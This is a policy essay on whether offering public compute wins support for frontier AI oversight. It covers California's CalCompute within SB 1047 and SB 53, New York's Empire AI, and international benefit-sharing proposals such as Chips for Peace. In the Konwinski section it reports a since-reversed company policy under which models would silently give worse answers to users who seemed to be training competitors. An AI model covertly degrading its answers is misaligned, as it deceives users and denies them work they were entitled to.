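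Bundling also gives power to whoever drafts the bundle. Casella and Macé describe an agenda setter who adds an item that all the voters mildly dislike. The bundle still passes because enough of them want the rest, though the added item would have failed by itself. Advocates who accept a package in principle should expect others to add items to it.

A legislature can also promise compute and then not fund it. A law that authorises a programme, such as the one for California's CalCompute, does not itself supply the money. Without funding, an advocate who dislikes capabilities work would get the oversight without the harm, but the critics would notice that they had been cheated. In a model of repeated voting by Carrubba and Volden, which Casella and Macé discuss, legislators who care enough about later votes keep supporting one another's projects, because anyone who defects will see their own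 projects fail later. Safety advocates will want more laws after the first one, so they have a selfish reason to see the compute funded. They could ask for a stated sum over several years, or begin with an access subsidy while they wait for a cluster.

Legislators may also adopt public AI in place of regulation. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) uses "public AI" to mean publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. This goes beyond public compute because the public body provides a working model as well as the chips. It might resemble a public option in banking, a national health service or a library. Despite its title, the paper presents public AI as both an alternative and a complement to regulation. Alongside rules that restrict private companies, a public service would give people another option, with public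 control over how its models are built.

That control does not extend to anyone else's models, so a public model creates no duty for private developers to test theirs or report incidents. But legislators under pressure to do something about AI will find it easier to vote for a new public service than to fight the largest companies, and the service may satisfy enough voters to end the pressure. If it does, the advocates' support would lower the chance of oversight in the test. A fall from 0.30 to 0.28 would lose 2 points, more than three times the 0.6 points lost from the extra chance of compute in the popular case.

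Vincent and colleagues reply that governments learn to regulate AI partly by building it. Officials who have trained and run a model know what to ask of a company that does the same. A public model also lets researchers study how a large system works, which private owners often prevent. They accept, however, that transparency can conflict with safety for some models. A September 2024 report from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator went further by defining "public AI" to include both publicly owned parts of the AI industry and utility-style rules for private firms.

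In *A critique of the call for public AI*, a response to the Vanderbilt report, Lockwood doubts that governments could deliver public AI. He works in AI infrastructure, and his main complaint is about staffing. He thinks it absurd to expect cheap, "mission-driven" experts when companies compete so hard for the same people, and he expects talent to keep leaving government until pay and working culture improve. If he is right, public AI will teach officials less than Vincent and colleagues hope, making it a weaker complement to regulation. It could still be a politically convenient substitute for regulation, since a legislator can announce a programme long before anyone knows whether it works.

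Another objection is that public compute would enrich large cloud companies. The AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that study the social effects of technology, criticised the NAIRR on this ground, and Davies and Vipra have the same worry about access subsidies. Some of those companies also develop frontier models, so the side payment goes to firms that the oversight would regulate, whether or not they drop their objections. The payment also gives people who distrust large technology companies, many of whom might otherwise support oversight, a reason to oppose the package.

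Publicly owned machines reduce this problem but don't remove it, because somebody still sells the chips. Lockwood argues that the public sector could not build a complete AI industry of its own. He points to the US Department of Energy and NSF, which have long relied on contractors for their supercomputers and, in his view, served science well. This shows that private suppliers can be compatible with a public purpose, but they could still gain political influence, depending on who gets the contracts and how easily the government could replace them. Concern about that influence could reasonably lead an advocate to favour a publicly owned cluster over cloud credits, despite the longer wait.

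Finally, advocates may lose some of their own supporters. People who want AI development to slow down or stop could see an endorsement of public compute as helping the other side. Any estimate of how many would leave is a guess. Under the test, if newly won academics raise the chance of oversight by six points and departing supporters lower it by four, the remaining two points are worth 2. That outweighs the 0.6 lost by backing a popular programme, but not the 4.8 lost by backing a struggling one. Advocates can answer that a modest academic cluster does little to speed up the largest laboratories. They can also stay neutral, which would lose them less loyalty than an endorsement and may be all that the critics wanted.

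### Concentrated power as a safety risk

The arguments so far treat public compute as a concession that advocates make to win support for oversight. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes a broader view of AI safety in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. But like Asawa and Gonzalez, he objects to confining frontier work to a few companies, and he considers the resulting concentration of power a danger in its own right.

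Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy under which its models could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. He compares the present with the early internet, when Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee made choices that kept the basic infrastructure open for anyone to build on, although large telecommunications and computing firms had strong incentives to close it. He wants a "research commons" for AI with frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, and public and philanthropic money. He also expects it to make AI safer, because he sees safety as "error correction" and more people could find mistakes.

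If Konwinski is right, the test should include another benefit, D, for the reduction in concentrated power, and the net harm becomes C − B − D. With the invented numbers, any D above 12 makes public compute worth supporting on its merits, even if it wins no votes for oversight.

How large D could be depends heavily on the size of the commons. A cluster that gives professors a few hundred GPUs does not take much power away from companies with hundreds of thousands. A commons big enough to reduce their power substantially would also support more capabilities work, so C would rise along with D. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest laboratories' budgets, and hopes that scarcity will push its researchers towards ideas that the laboratories overlook. That is plausible for research, but it does less about concentrated power, since the companies would still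 own the strongest systems. His case for error correction is also strongest where a mistake is small enough to learn from, and weaker for a biological weapon or a dangerous model whose weights are already public.

He does not propose legal duties on developers or suggest that a commons would make researchers more willing to accept them. His argument can even weaken an advocate's bargaining position. If an advocate openly regards public compute as part of safety, the critics know the advocate will support it whatever they do about oversight, so they need not offer anything in return.

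## Did California's public cloud offer win over universities, startups and open-source developers?

California is the closest thing to a test of whether public compute wins support for frontier oversight, because its legislators twice put public compute and duties on frontier developers into the same bill. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Governor Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later.

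The offer seems to have won over one economic-justice group, and perhaps the University of California, which stood to host the machines. In the letters that legislative committees quoted, no university, startup or open-source organisation gave CalCompute as its reason for supporting either bill. Some organisations that wanted public compute still opposed the bills' duties.

### What the two bills required

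SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, secure the model against theft and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable severe harm, and withhold it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and updated the bill's scope.

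According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a developer whose model caused serious harm could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained on $100 million of compute, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million.

SB 53 relies on disclosure instead. A developer above the same compute threshold, with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and may not retaliate against employees who report serious risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 does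 not require developers to undergo audits or keep the ability to shut a model down.

CalCompute was to be a cloud platform fully owned by the public, with staff to run it and help people use it. Under the first drafts of SB 1047, the state's technology department would have hired consultants to plan the platform, whose main purpose would have been research into the safe deployment of large models. SB 53 gives the planning to a 14-member consortium: four members from universities and national laboratories, three from unions, three from public-interest groups, and four technical experts. The consortium must recommend how to fund and govern the platform and who should get to use it. The bill sets neither the number of chips nor the time any group would get on them.

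### How CalCompute got into SB 1047

Shortly after the veto, Scott Alexander described the bill's history on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, relying mostly on anonymous supporters of the bill. He writes that Economic Security Project Action, which he calls a "generic progressive nonprofit" from outside the AI safety movement, came up with the idea of CalCompute. Then "apparently someone made some kind of deal", and the group's wish list and the safety advocates' became a single bill. Alexander does not say who made the deal or what either side gave up, and "apparently" suggests that he heard about it secondhand.

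The sponsors' public statements fit his account. In California, a bill's sponsors are the organisations that promote it alongside its author. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, the Californian affiliate of Economic Security Project Action. The affiliate announced the bill on the day Wiener introduced it, under the headline *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), and the safety tests came second in the announcement. The affiliate's director, Teri Olle, complained that a handful of corporations dominate AI and that people with brilliant ideas cannot afford the computing to pursue them.

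SB 1047's other two sponsors promoted its safety provisions. In letters quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Center for AI Safety wrote about catastrophic risk, and Encode Justice wrote about testing, cybersecurity and monitoring. Neither quoted passage mentions CalCompute.

The sponsors' behavior is consistent with having combined two separate sets of goals, but it does not show that either side disliked what the other wanted. When the Senate passed the bill in May 2024, Olle welcomed its "sector-wide preventative safety measures" in a statement from Economic Security California Action (2024). She presented the safety rules and the public cloud as two ways to make technology companies serve the public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund later joined a coalition that wants more investment in scientific computing. The deal may therefore have been more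 an alliance of groups with overlapping aims than a trade of concessions.

Either way, safety advocates gained a lasting ally in Economic Security California Action, which was mainly concerned with economic power and also co-sponsored SB 53. But gaining that ally is different from winning over academics. Wiener included CalCompute in SB 1047 when he introduced it, before professors or programmers had a bill to object to, and nothing in Alexander's account suggests that anyone negotiated with them.

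Allying with groups on the left can also lose safety advocates some goodwill among technologists, the people a computing programme is supposed to attract. Dean Ball, a technology policy writer who opposed SB 1047, worried after the veto that safety advocates would form an "unholy alliance" with unions and campaigners against misinformation. He regarded the safety movement as broadly pro-technology and wanted it to stay that way. Ball was thinking mainly of actors' unions and tighter rules on how people use AI, and he does not complain about CalCompute in the passage that Alexander quotes.

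Alexander was surprised that socialist magazines covered SB 1047 so fairly. He thought the left had once seen safety advocates as stooges of the technology companies, and that the fight over the bill had shown otherwise. On his account, the advocates impressed these critics by showing they were willing to oppose rich companies, and they could have done that without offering public compute.

### Supporters and opponents of each version

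Committee staff list the organisations that register a position on a bill. The table counts the entries in four of these lists, each for a bill version that included CalCompute.

| Bill and date | Main duties on developers | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, April 2024 | Safety protocols before training, testing, shutdown ability, limits on release | 41 | 9 |
| SB 53, April 2025 | Whistleblower protection | 16 | 0 |
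| SB 53, July 2025 | Whistleblower protection, published safety protocols, incident reports | 40 | 6 |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The same, but narrower | 56 | 9 |

These counts are rough. Encode appears under three names in the last two lists, and four opponents in each of those lists would have dropped their opposition if Wiener had amended the bill as they wanted. The SB 1047 list is also early, from before OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it.

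The two earliest versions of SB 53 are the most useful comparison. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a bill containing only whistleblower protections and CalCompute, and the committee received no letters against it in time for the hearing. In July, Wiener added duties to publish safety protocols and report incidents, leaving CalCompute unchanged. Within days the bill had six opponents, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which had campaigned for the NAIRR. CalCompute may have made the duties easier for these groups to accept, but not enough to stop them from opposing the bill.

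The Senate first passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0, before the July amendments added further duties. At that point the bill covered a public computing plan and whistleblower protections, neither of which had attracted organised opposition. The Assembly privacy committee's 10 to 0 vote that summer is better evidence that the later duties were acceptable.

SB 1047 lost support in the Senate, which passed it by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024 and by 29 to 9 when it came back from the Assembly. Both versions included CalCompute.

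### Universities

The University of California is the university the offer most likely won over. It was not among the supporters of SB 1047 in April 2024 or SB 53 in April 2025, but it had joined SB 53's supporters by July. It had good reason to support SB 53, because the bill requires the consortium to make reasonable efforts to establish CalCompute within the university and allows the university to accept private donations for it.

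However, the committees do not quote any reason from the university, and there are other possible explanations. The hosting clause was already in the April text, so it does not explain why the university's name appeared only later. The university may have sent its letter late, or it may have been responding to a June report on frontier AI that Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, helped to lead. If the clause did win the university's support, that supports the earlier point that an offer works better on an organised institution, especially one that can see exactly what it would receive.

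A few other academic bodies backed SB 53, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. That centre studies how to make AI safe, so it had reason to support the bill's duties without being offered any computing. The same goes for Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two best-known academics who endorsed SB 1047. In the statements the Senate committee quotes, both talk about the dangers of powerful systems without mentioning access to chips.

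The most telling case on the other side is Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. CalCompute should have pleased academics like her. In March 2024 she told the Washington Post that the public sector was "now significantly lagging in resources and talent compared to that of industry". The article also reported that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 GPUs for all its work. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted both passages to explain why California needed CalCompute.

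Li then opposed the bill in a *Fortune* article. According to another writer's account, which Alexander reproduces, she argued that SB 1047's "kill switch" would in effect destroy the open-source AI community. The writer calls this claim false and points out that Li had founded a startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned hard against the bill. That is a possible conflict of interest, though it does not show that she doubted her own argument. Nancy Pelosi cited the article in her statement against the bill, and so did a group of members of Congress.

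More computing power would not have answered Li's objection. If the duties had made companies stop publishing their models, a professor with time on CalCompute would have had fewer good models to run on it. So an academic could want the cluster and still think the rest of the bill would leave researchers worse off.

### Startups

Startups did support SB 1047. The April 2024 list of supporters includes AI companies such as Elicit and Imbue, along with a few small venture funds. Some of them may have wanted CalCompute, but the bill had other attractions for a young company. At the time, it required cloud providers and frontier developers to publish their prices and not to discriminate between customers, which Wiener presented as help for startups competing with larger firms. He also assured startups that the vast majority of them would have no new duties. A safety-minded founder might have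 supported the bill for its safety requirements alone. The committee's analysis doesn't report which of these reasons mattered to any of the companies.

Many startup investors opposed the bill. Alexander names Andreessen Horowitz, Ron Conway and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. He describes CalCompute as a way for academics and others to train useful models "without needing to beg VCs for big bucks". Founders who cannot raise money would welcome that, but it offers nothing to investors whose companies already can. If founders take their political cues from their investors, a public cluster would do little to win their support.

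Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, is the clearest example of a group that welcomed public compute but still opposed the bill that offered it. In its letter against SB 1047, it commended the inclusion of CalCompute but argued that the bill's duties would favour the largest existing models, lead to fewer new ones and entrench the leading companies. The association raised this concern even though public compute is supposed to address it by helping newcomers enter the market. In 2025 it also opposed SB 53, arguing that the bill's definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that its paperwork would burden startups.

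TechNet and SIIA did much the same. Both were registered as opponents of SB 1047 in April 2024, five months before they signed the letter supporting the CREATE AI Act. They plainly wanted public compute, but they could ask Congress for it without accepting any duties, so California's offer gave them little reason to drop their opposition.

None of these three associations represents only startups, and large companies have a lot of influence in bodies like them, so their opposition does not show what a founder with four employees and no GPUs thought. But unlike most such founders, the associations are organised enough to write letters and testify.

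### Open-source developers

Open-source developers had the least to gain from CalCompute and the most specific complaint about SB 1047. The April 2024 draft required a developer to be able to stop a model from running, including every copy and every model derived from it, on every computer. Nobody can do that once the weights are public. The developer also had to take reasonable steps to prevent other people from using a derived model to cause mass harm. The bill later changed several times, and supporters insisted that it didn't threaten open-source work, but open-source developers still feared liability, as Howard did.

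Besides computing, the draft offered the open-source community an advisory committee on open-source AI, which the new state regulator would have had to appoint and consult about future policy. No open-source organisation appears among the supporters in any of the four lists. Hugging Face and EleutherAI are not listed as supporters or opponents in any of them, although both signed the November 2024 letter in favour of the NAIRR. They may have had other reasons for staying out of a state debate, but the offer of a public cluster did not win their public support.

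SB 53 addressed these critics' objection by changing the shutdown requirement. In July 2025, the Assembly committee accepted that developers cannot shut down open-weight models they no longer control. Wiener agreed to an amendment that would only require developers to disclose whether they could shut down the models they did control. The committee's September summary no longer included even that requirement, though trade associations were still asking for clearer treatment of open-source models at that point.

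### Why SB 53 succeeded

Both bills contained CalCompute, so it cannot explain why one became law and the other did not. Several other things changed between 2024 and 2025. CalCompute might have helped both bills a little, but testing that would require two bills with the same duties, only one of which offered the computing, and California never had such a pair.

Most obviously, the duties became lighter, and they kept getting lighter as SB 53 moved through the Assembly. The September edition of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists over a dozen changes Wiener had made since July to address opponents' concerns. He dropped the independent audits that were to begin in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. None of the listed changes made CalCompute larger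 or more certain.

After the veto, Ball suggested breaking SB 1047 into smaller pieces and asked whether there should be audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements for frontier developers. He thought "something sensible would emerge" if people put real effort into any one of these. SB 53 included two of the three. Ball did not ask for public compute in return for his agreement, at least in the passage that Alexander quotes.

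SB 53's sponsors could also present their bill as the advice of the governor's own experts. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom set up a working group led by Chayes, Li and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Its final report, in June 2025, recommended more transparency, a system for reporting incidents and stronger protection for whistleblowers. The report endorsed no particular bill, so it does not make Li a supporter of SB 53, but legislators could no longer cite her as easily against any regulation of frontier models. She came closer to the advocates' position by helping to write the recommendations, and CalCompute was not among those the sponsors credited to the report.

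Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly than it had SB 1047. According to Alexander, it came round to the earlier bill only after Wiener took account of its comments. In 2025 it wrote to the Assembly committee to praise SB 53 for using disclosure in place of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It added that it and several competitors already did most of what the bill required. Anthropic had signed the national letter for the NAIRR, so it did not oppose public compute, but its letter on SB 53 does not mention CalCompute.

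Finally, Governor Newsom alone decided the fate of both bills. SB 1047 passed both houses, and Californians favoured it by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on, but Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it covered only the largest models, ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting, and was not based on evidence. Alexander finds this unconvincing and suspects that Newsom was returning a favour to donors such as Conway, but offers no direct evidence. Whichever explanation is right, a few more professors on the list of supporters would probably not have changed the result. In 2025 Newsom was considering a much milder bill based on a report he had commissioned.

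### New York's separate cluster

New York provides a partial comparison because its legislature passed rules for frontier developers that were, on paper, tougher than California's, without attaching a computing programme like CalCompute. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that both houses passed in 2025 required developers to have safety plans and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with SB 53's usual 15 days. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for a repeat violation.

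But they already had Empire AI, which the state was paying for separately. SB 53's sponsors cited New York's cluster as a model for CalCompute. A professor in Buffalo could expect time on a public machine whatever happened to the RAISE Act, so nobody could offer that machine in exchange for supporting the bill. This shows that a legislature can pass frontier oversight without bundling it with public compute. Public compute may still have helped advocates, because having a cluster of their own may have made New York's academics less resentful of the large companies and readier to accept rules.

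### An offer without money

One defence of the bargain is that California never made a serious offer. When legislators voted on SB 53, they offered researchers and startups a consortium's report, due by 1 January 2027, on how the state might build a cluster. The consortium dissolves once it delivers the report. The Legislature would then have to decide whether to build anything, and find the money.

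The CalCompute section of SB 53 takes effect only if the Legislature funds it in a budget or another law. Without that money, the law requires neither the consortium nor the report. The duties on developers carry no such condition, so they needed no further vote after Newsom signed the bill.

Because the money was uncertain, California's experience is a poor guide to what a generous offer could achieve. A startup founder deciding in 2025 whether to support SB 53 had no reason to expect any computing power from it for years. A bill that guaranteed a set number of chip-hours from a set date might have attracted more support, though it would not have addressed Li's worry about open-source models or Chamber of Progress's worry about incumbents.

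Private donors could supply some of the money, as they have for Empire AI. The Future of Life Institute, which supported SB 1047, warned the Senate committee in 2024 that the most likely donors were the companies the bill would regulate. It argued that if a public cluster depended on these companies, they could gain influence over it and over later attempts at regulation. The institute asked Wiener to limit donors' say in the project and to use public money first where possible.

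## Would compute access win developing countries' support for oversight?

In the international version of this trade, governments that control advanced AI chips would offer poorer countries computing power, access to trained models or technical help. In return, those countries would adopt safety rules for frontier AI, or let inspectors check how developers use large data centres on their territory. Few developing countries have a company that could train a frontier model, so most would be promising to regulate an industry they don't yet have.

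Their promise could still be useful. If a few countries regulate strictly, a developer can move its training to one that doesn't, and smugglers can route chips through it. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, describe this as a collective action problem. All states may gain from common safety standards, but each has a reason to ignore them, especially if it fears for its own AI industry. Making access to AI's benefits conditional on compliance would give them a reason to comply. *Sharing the AI Windfall* similarly argues that the US government could use money or monitored access to private models to secure agreements it wants.

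Both works are part of the literature on "benefit sharing", which Dennis and colleagues define as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic and social benefits of AI. Writers on the subject most often cite nuclear diplomacy as a precedent.

### The nuclear precedent

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give fissile material to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, agriculture and electricity. The United States then signed agreements to supply other countries with research reactors, fuel and training, on condition that they use them for peaceful purposes.

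The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957, charged with promoting civilian nuclear technology and checking that nobody diverted it to weapons. At first its inspectors mostly checked only the reactors and materials that an agreement covered, so a country could accept inspection of an imported reactor while running another one uninspected.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, required much more. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. In exchange, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article doesn't specify an amount of money or a number of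 reactors. In Article VI, the nuclear powers also promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. It is hard to say how many joined because of Article IV, which offers help with civilian nuclear technology. Many members had no realistic prospect of building a bomb, and others wanted their neighbours to be bound or relied on an ally's protection. These states might have signed without the offer.

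India's nuclear programme shows the risk of giving such help. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to operate. India promised to use them peacefully, but the reactor predated the IAEA's inspections and never came under them. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from its spent fuel and used it in the country's first nuclear test, in May 1974, which the government called a peaceful nuclear explosion. India was outside the NPT, so the test is stronger evidence against giving help on trust than against the treaty's exchange of help for full inspection. But inspectors also missed a weapons programme that Iraq, an NPT member, hid until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had concentrated on the sites it declared.

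After India's nuclear test, the supplier countries agreed among themselves to restrict sensitive exports. Several developing countries saw this as going back on Article IV. Dennis and colleagues add that the treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states has become more contentious over time, even though the restrictions improved global security. An AI agreement under which a few countries could train frontier models and everyone else had to accept inspection would invite the same complaint.

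Competition between suppliers was another weakness, because a buyer who dislikes the conditions one seller attaches to an export can try the other. American and Soviet firms competed to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries while their governments negotiated arms control, according to AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*. The article treats this as an encouraging sign that rivals can compete and cooperate at once.

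### Where the comparison fails

The comparison is usually between AI chips and highly enriched uranium, the material for one kind of nuclear bomb. Both are physical, expensive and hard to make. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that these properties make compute easier to control than data, algorithms or trained models, which people can easily copy.

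Chips, however, have far more harmless uses than enriched uranium. Undeclared weapons-grade uranium is alarming in itself, but an inspector who finds a data centre with 10,000 GPUs must still work out what it is doing. Researchers have proposed hardware that could report how a chip was used without revealing everything about the work. Nobody yet knows how well it would resist a determined government, and even nuclear inspection took decades to develop.

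Unlike a reactor, a trained model can also be copied and spread beyond anyone's control. If a country trains a dangerous model on donated chips and somebody publishes the weights, confiscating the chips does little to contain the model.

Access to computing is easier to withdraw than nuclear aid. Canada could not take back the plutonium, but a cloud provider can cut off a user's computing in minutes. A donor can therefore offer a lot of help without handing over anything permanent. That appeals to the donor but is worrying for a recipient that comes to depend on the help.

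### Chips for Peace

The most developed version of the bargain comes from Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI. O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes an agreement led by the United States and its democratic allies, under which members make three commitments:

- They regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
- The members that gain most from AI share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America).
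- They coordinate to stop non-members from undercutting the agreement, for instance through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

An intergovernmental body would set the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the largest users of cloud computing and test models for dangerous capabilities before release. A model without such capabilities would fall outside the agreement. O'Keefe suggests checking on governments through inspections by the central body, reviews by other members, and the intelligence and diplomacy of powerful states. A government that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier hardware and software. The threat is credible because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain.

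The shared benefits compensate countries for accepting the other two commitments. O'Keefe thinks the likely recipients should lead in saying what they want, and his list of possibilities includes subsidised access to frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, dedicated inference capacity, domestic capacity-building and cash. Inference means running a finished model, so the only computing on the list is for using AI rather than training it. He is wary of sharing anything a country could keep after defecting, such as compute and model weights.

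This is a safer offer than a cluster, but it may disappoint the governments that care most about independence. Dennis and colleagues call their aim technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs. A country that can only use an American company's model has gained a service that the company or the US government can withdraw.

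*Chips for Peace* relies on exclusion as well as generosity, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on exclusion more openly. It describes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. A country that can buy chips today would have to regulate to keep buying them. This would cost the chip-holding states far less than a subsidy, but it would give importing countries little. Dennis and colleagues warn about a closely related tactic, in which powerful states introduce new trade controls and then offer to ease them in return for an agreement that mainly preserves their lead.

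Certification could also shut out countries that are willing to regulate but not yet able to. Sastry and colleagues observe that a state's administrative capacity is closely tied to its level of development, so withholding compute from states that lack this capacity will mostly exclude poor ones. They add that some countries in the Global South could already administer such rules, and that helping others build the capacity would ease the problem.

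### What the Oxford and GovAI researchers conclude

Dennis and colleagues, several of whom work at GovAI or the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, are more cautious than O'Keefe about whether the bargain would work. They compare three things that rich countries could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and the money AI earns. They see some advantages in sharing compute, since recipients can use it for many purposes and donors can adjust the amount through the cloud. Donors could subsidise particular developers, or they could pool machines and allocate time on them, as European countries pooled money for the CERN physics laboratory.

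They also see several ways the offer could fail. The simplest is that donors don't pay. The UN has long asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income in foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target. A government deciding whether to accept inspection in return for future computing has good reason to consider that record.

Another difficulty is that developing countries may get some of the benefits without an agreement. People in over 150 countries have downloaded Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, and the price of using leading models has been falling. Price was still a barrier when Dennis and colleagues wrote in early 2025. Moderate use of a leading model, defined as a million input tokens and a million output tokens, cost about $18 a month, equal to 9% of average monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If prices keep falling, subsidised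 access will be worth less in negotiations each year, although the newest models may always cost more.

Sharing compute could either reduce or increase competition. A country that expects a share of the benefits may decide not to race for its own frontier model. But if the help brings it close enough to the leader to have a chance of winning, it may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. This is an argument for sharing money or finished services with potential rivals, and for sharing chips mainly with countries too far behind to compete, which also have the least frontier development to oversee.

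### A reserved share of existing capacity

Sastry and colleagues distinguish "negative redistribution", which makes compute harder for some countries to get, from "positive redistribution", which makes sure others get some. They think simply reserving chips for delivery to the Global South would usually work poorly for now, because large data centres need specialised knowledge, electricity and water. Training programmes and shared regional facilities could help, but would take years to make a difference. For the nearer term, they suggest reserving a fraction of existing computing capacity for AI development or use in the Global South, at subsidised cost.

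They don't name a fraction, but 1% of a 100,000-GPU cluster would be 1,000 GPUs, or 24,000 chip-hours a day, over three times what Empire AI's Beta supplies. This would not require building a power station first, but someone would have to decide who qualifies and stop better-off users from taking the discount. The machines would also stay in rich countries, under those countries' laws.

In a footnote, Sastry and colleagues raise the opposite worry, that spreading compute across many states could make it harder to coordinate on responsible use. If each holder of compute independently keeps to an agreement with a probability of 95%, the chance that all comply is about 77% with five holders and about 36% with 20. Full compliance is necessary only if a single defector could cause the harm, which is plausible for a state with a frontier-scale cluster and much less so for one with a few hundred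 GPUs. Giving a state a reserved share of somebody else's cloud would not add an independent holder. In another footnote, Sastry and colleagues cite work arguing that wider access would help coordination by making AI development more visible, and they leave open whether the overall effect would be to help or hinder it.

These proposals come from a small group of people. Lennart Heim co-wrote the paper on computing power, the benefit-sharing report and GovAI's 2022 advice on the NAIRR, and O'Keefe is among the paper's co-authors. The group's agreement that compute could help win cooperation is therefore weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, and few of its members represent a government that would be offered compute.

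### What governments have asked for and been given

In September 2024, the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI proposed a network of centres offering expertise, computing and training data, and a global fund to help pay for these resources. It also proposed a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. The body presented access and governance as parts of one programme, but did not make a country's access depend on accepting duties for frontier developers.

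The General Assembly had already passed two resolutions that year. The United States led one in March on safe and trustworthy AI, and *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that it had more than 120 co-sponsors. China led the other in July, on access to AI for developing countries, and Vedomosti reports that 140 states backed it. The UN has 193 members, so at least 67 must have supported both. Those governments endorsed safety in principle and asked for access without having to trade one for the other. Both resolutions are non-binding, so governments could support them without taking on legal obligations.

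The panel and the dialogue now exist. Mills reports that the panel's 40 experts began a three-year term in February 2026. The fund has taken longer. At the India AI summit in New Delhi that month, Secretary-General António Guterres called for $3 billion to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). He called the sum a target and did not specify an amount of computing. He also spoke of common safety measures and preventing misuse, but did not make either a condition of receiving money.

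Three billion dollars would not buy much compute. At the price of Empire AI's Beta, $40 million for 288 GPUs, it would buy 21,600 GPUs. Even if each counted as four H100s, they would have less computing power than xAI's 2024 cluster. If 130 countries shared them equally, each would get about 166. Buying them would leave the fund nothing for electricity or the other things Guterres wants.

Actual commitments have been smaller. Dennis and colleagues list a $100 million American pledge to build capacity and widen access in developing countries, and a programme of about the same size for Africa from Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners. The US export credit bank authorised nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help countries buy American AI. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion private initiative in Kenya,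 but it covers digital services in general. Dennis and colleagues don't mention any requirement that recipients adopt frontier oversight.

China has been making its own offers. Mills reports that it launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries. According to a Brookings essay on African AI safety research, China is Africa's leading supplier of AI technology, and Huawei said in 2023 that it would invest $430 million in AI infrastructure there over five years. O'Keefe expects Chinese aid to come with fewer conditions. If it does, a Western offer tied to inspections has to provide enough extra benefit to outweigh its stricter conditions.

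### Has an offer changed any government's position?

None of these UN decisions, summit proposals and aid programmes shows a government accepting frontier oversight in exchange for compute, but none of them offered that trade. The lack of examples is therefore weak evidence that governments would refuse a serious offer.

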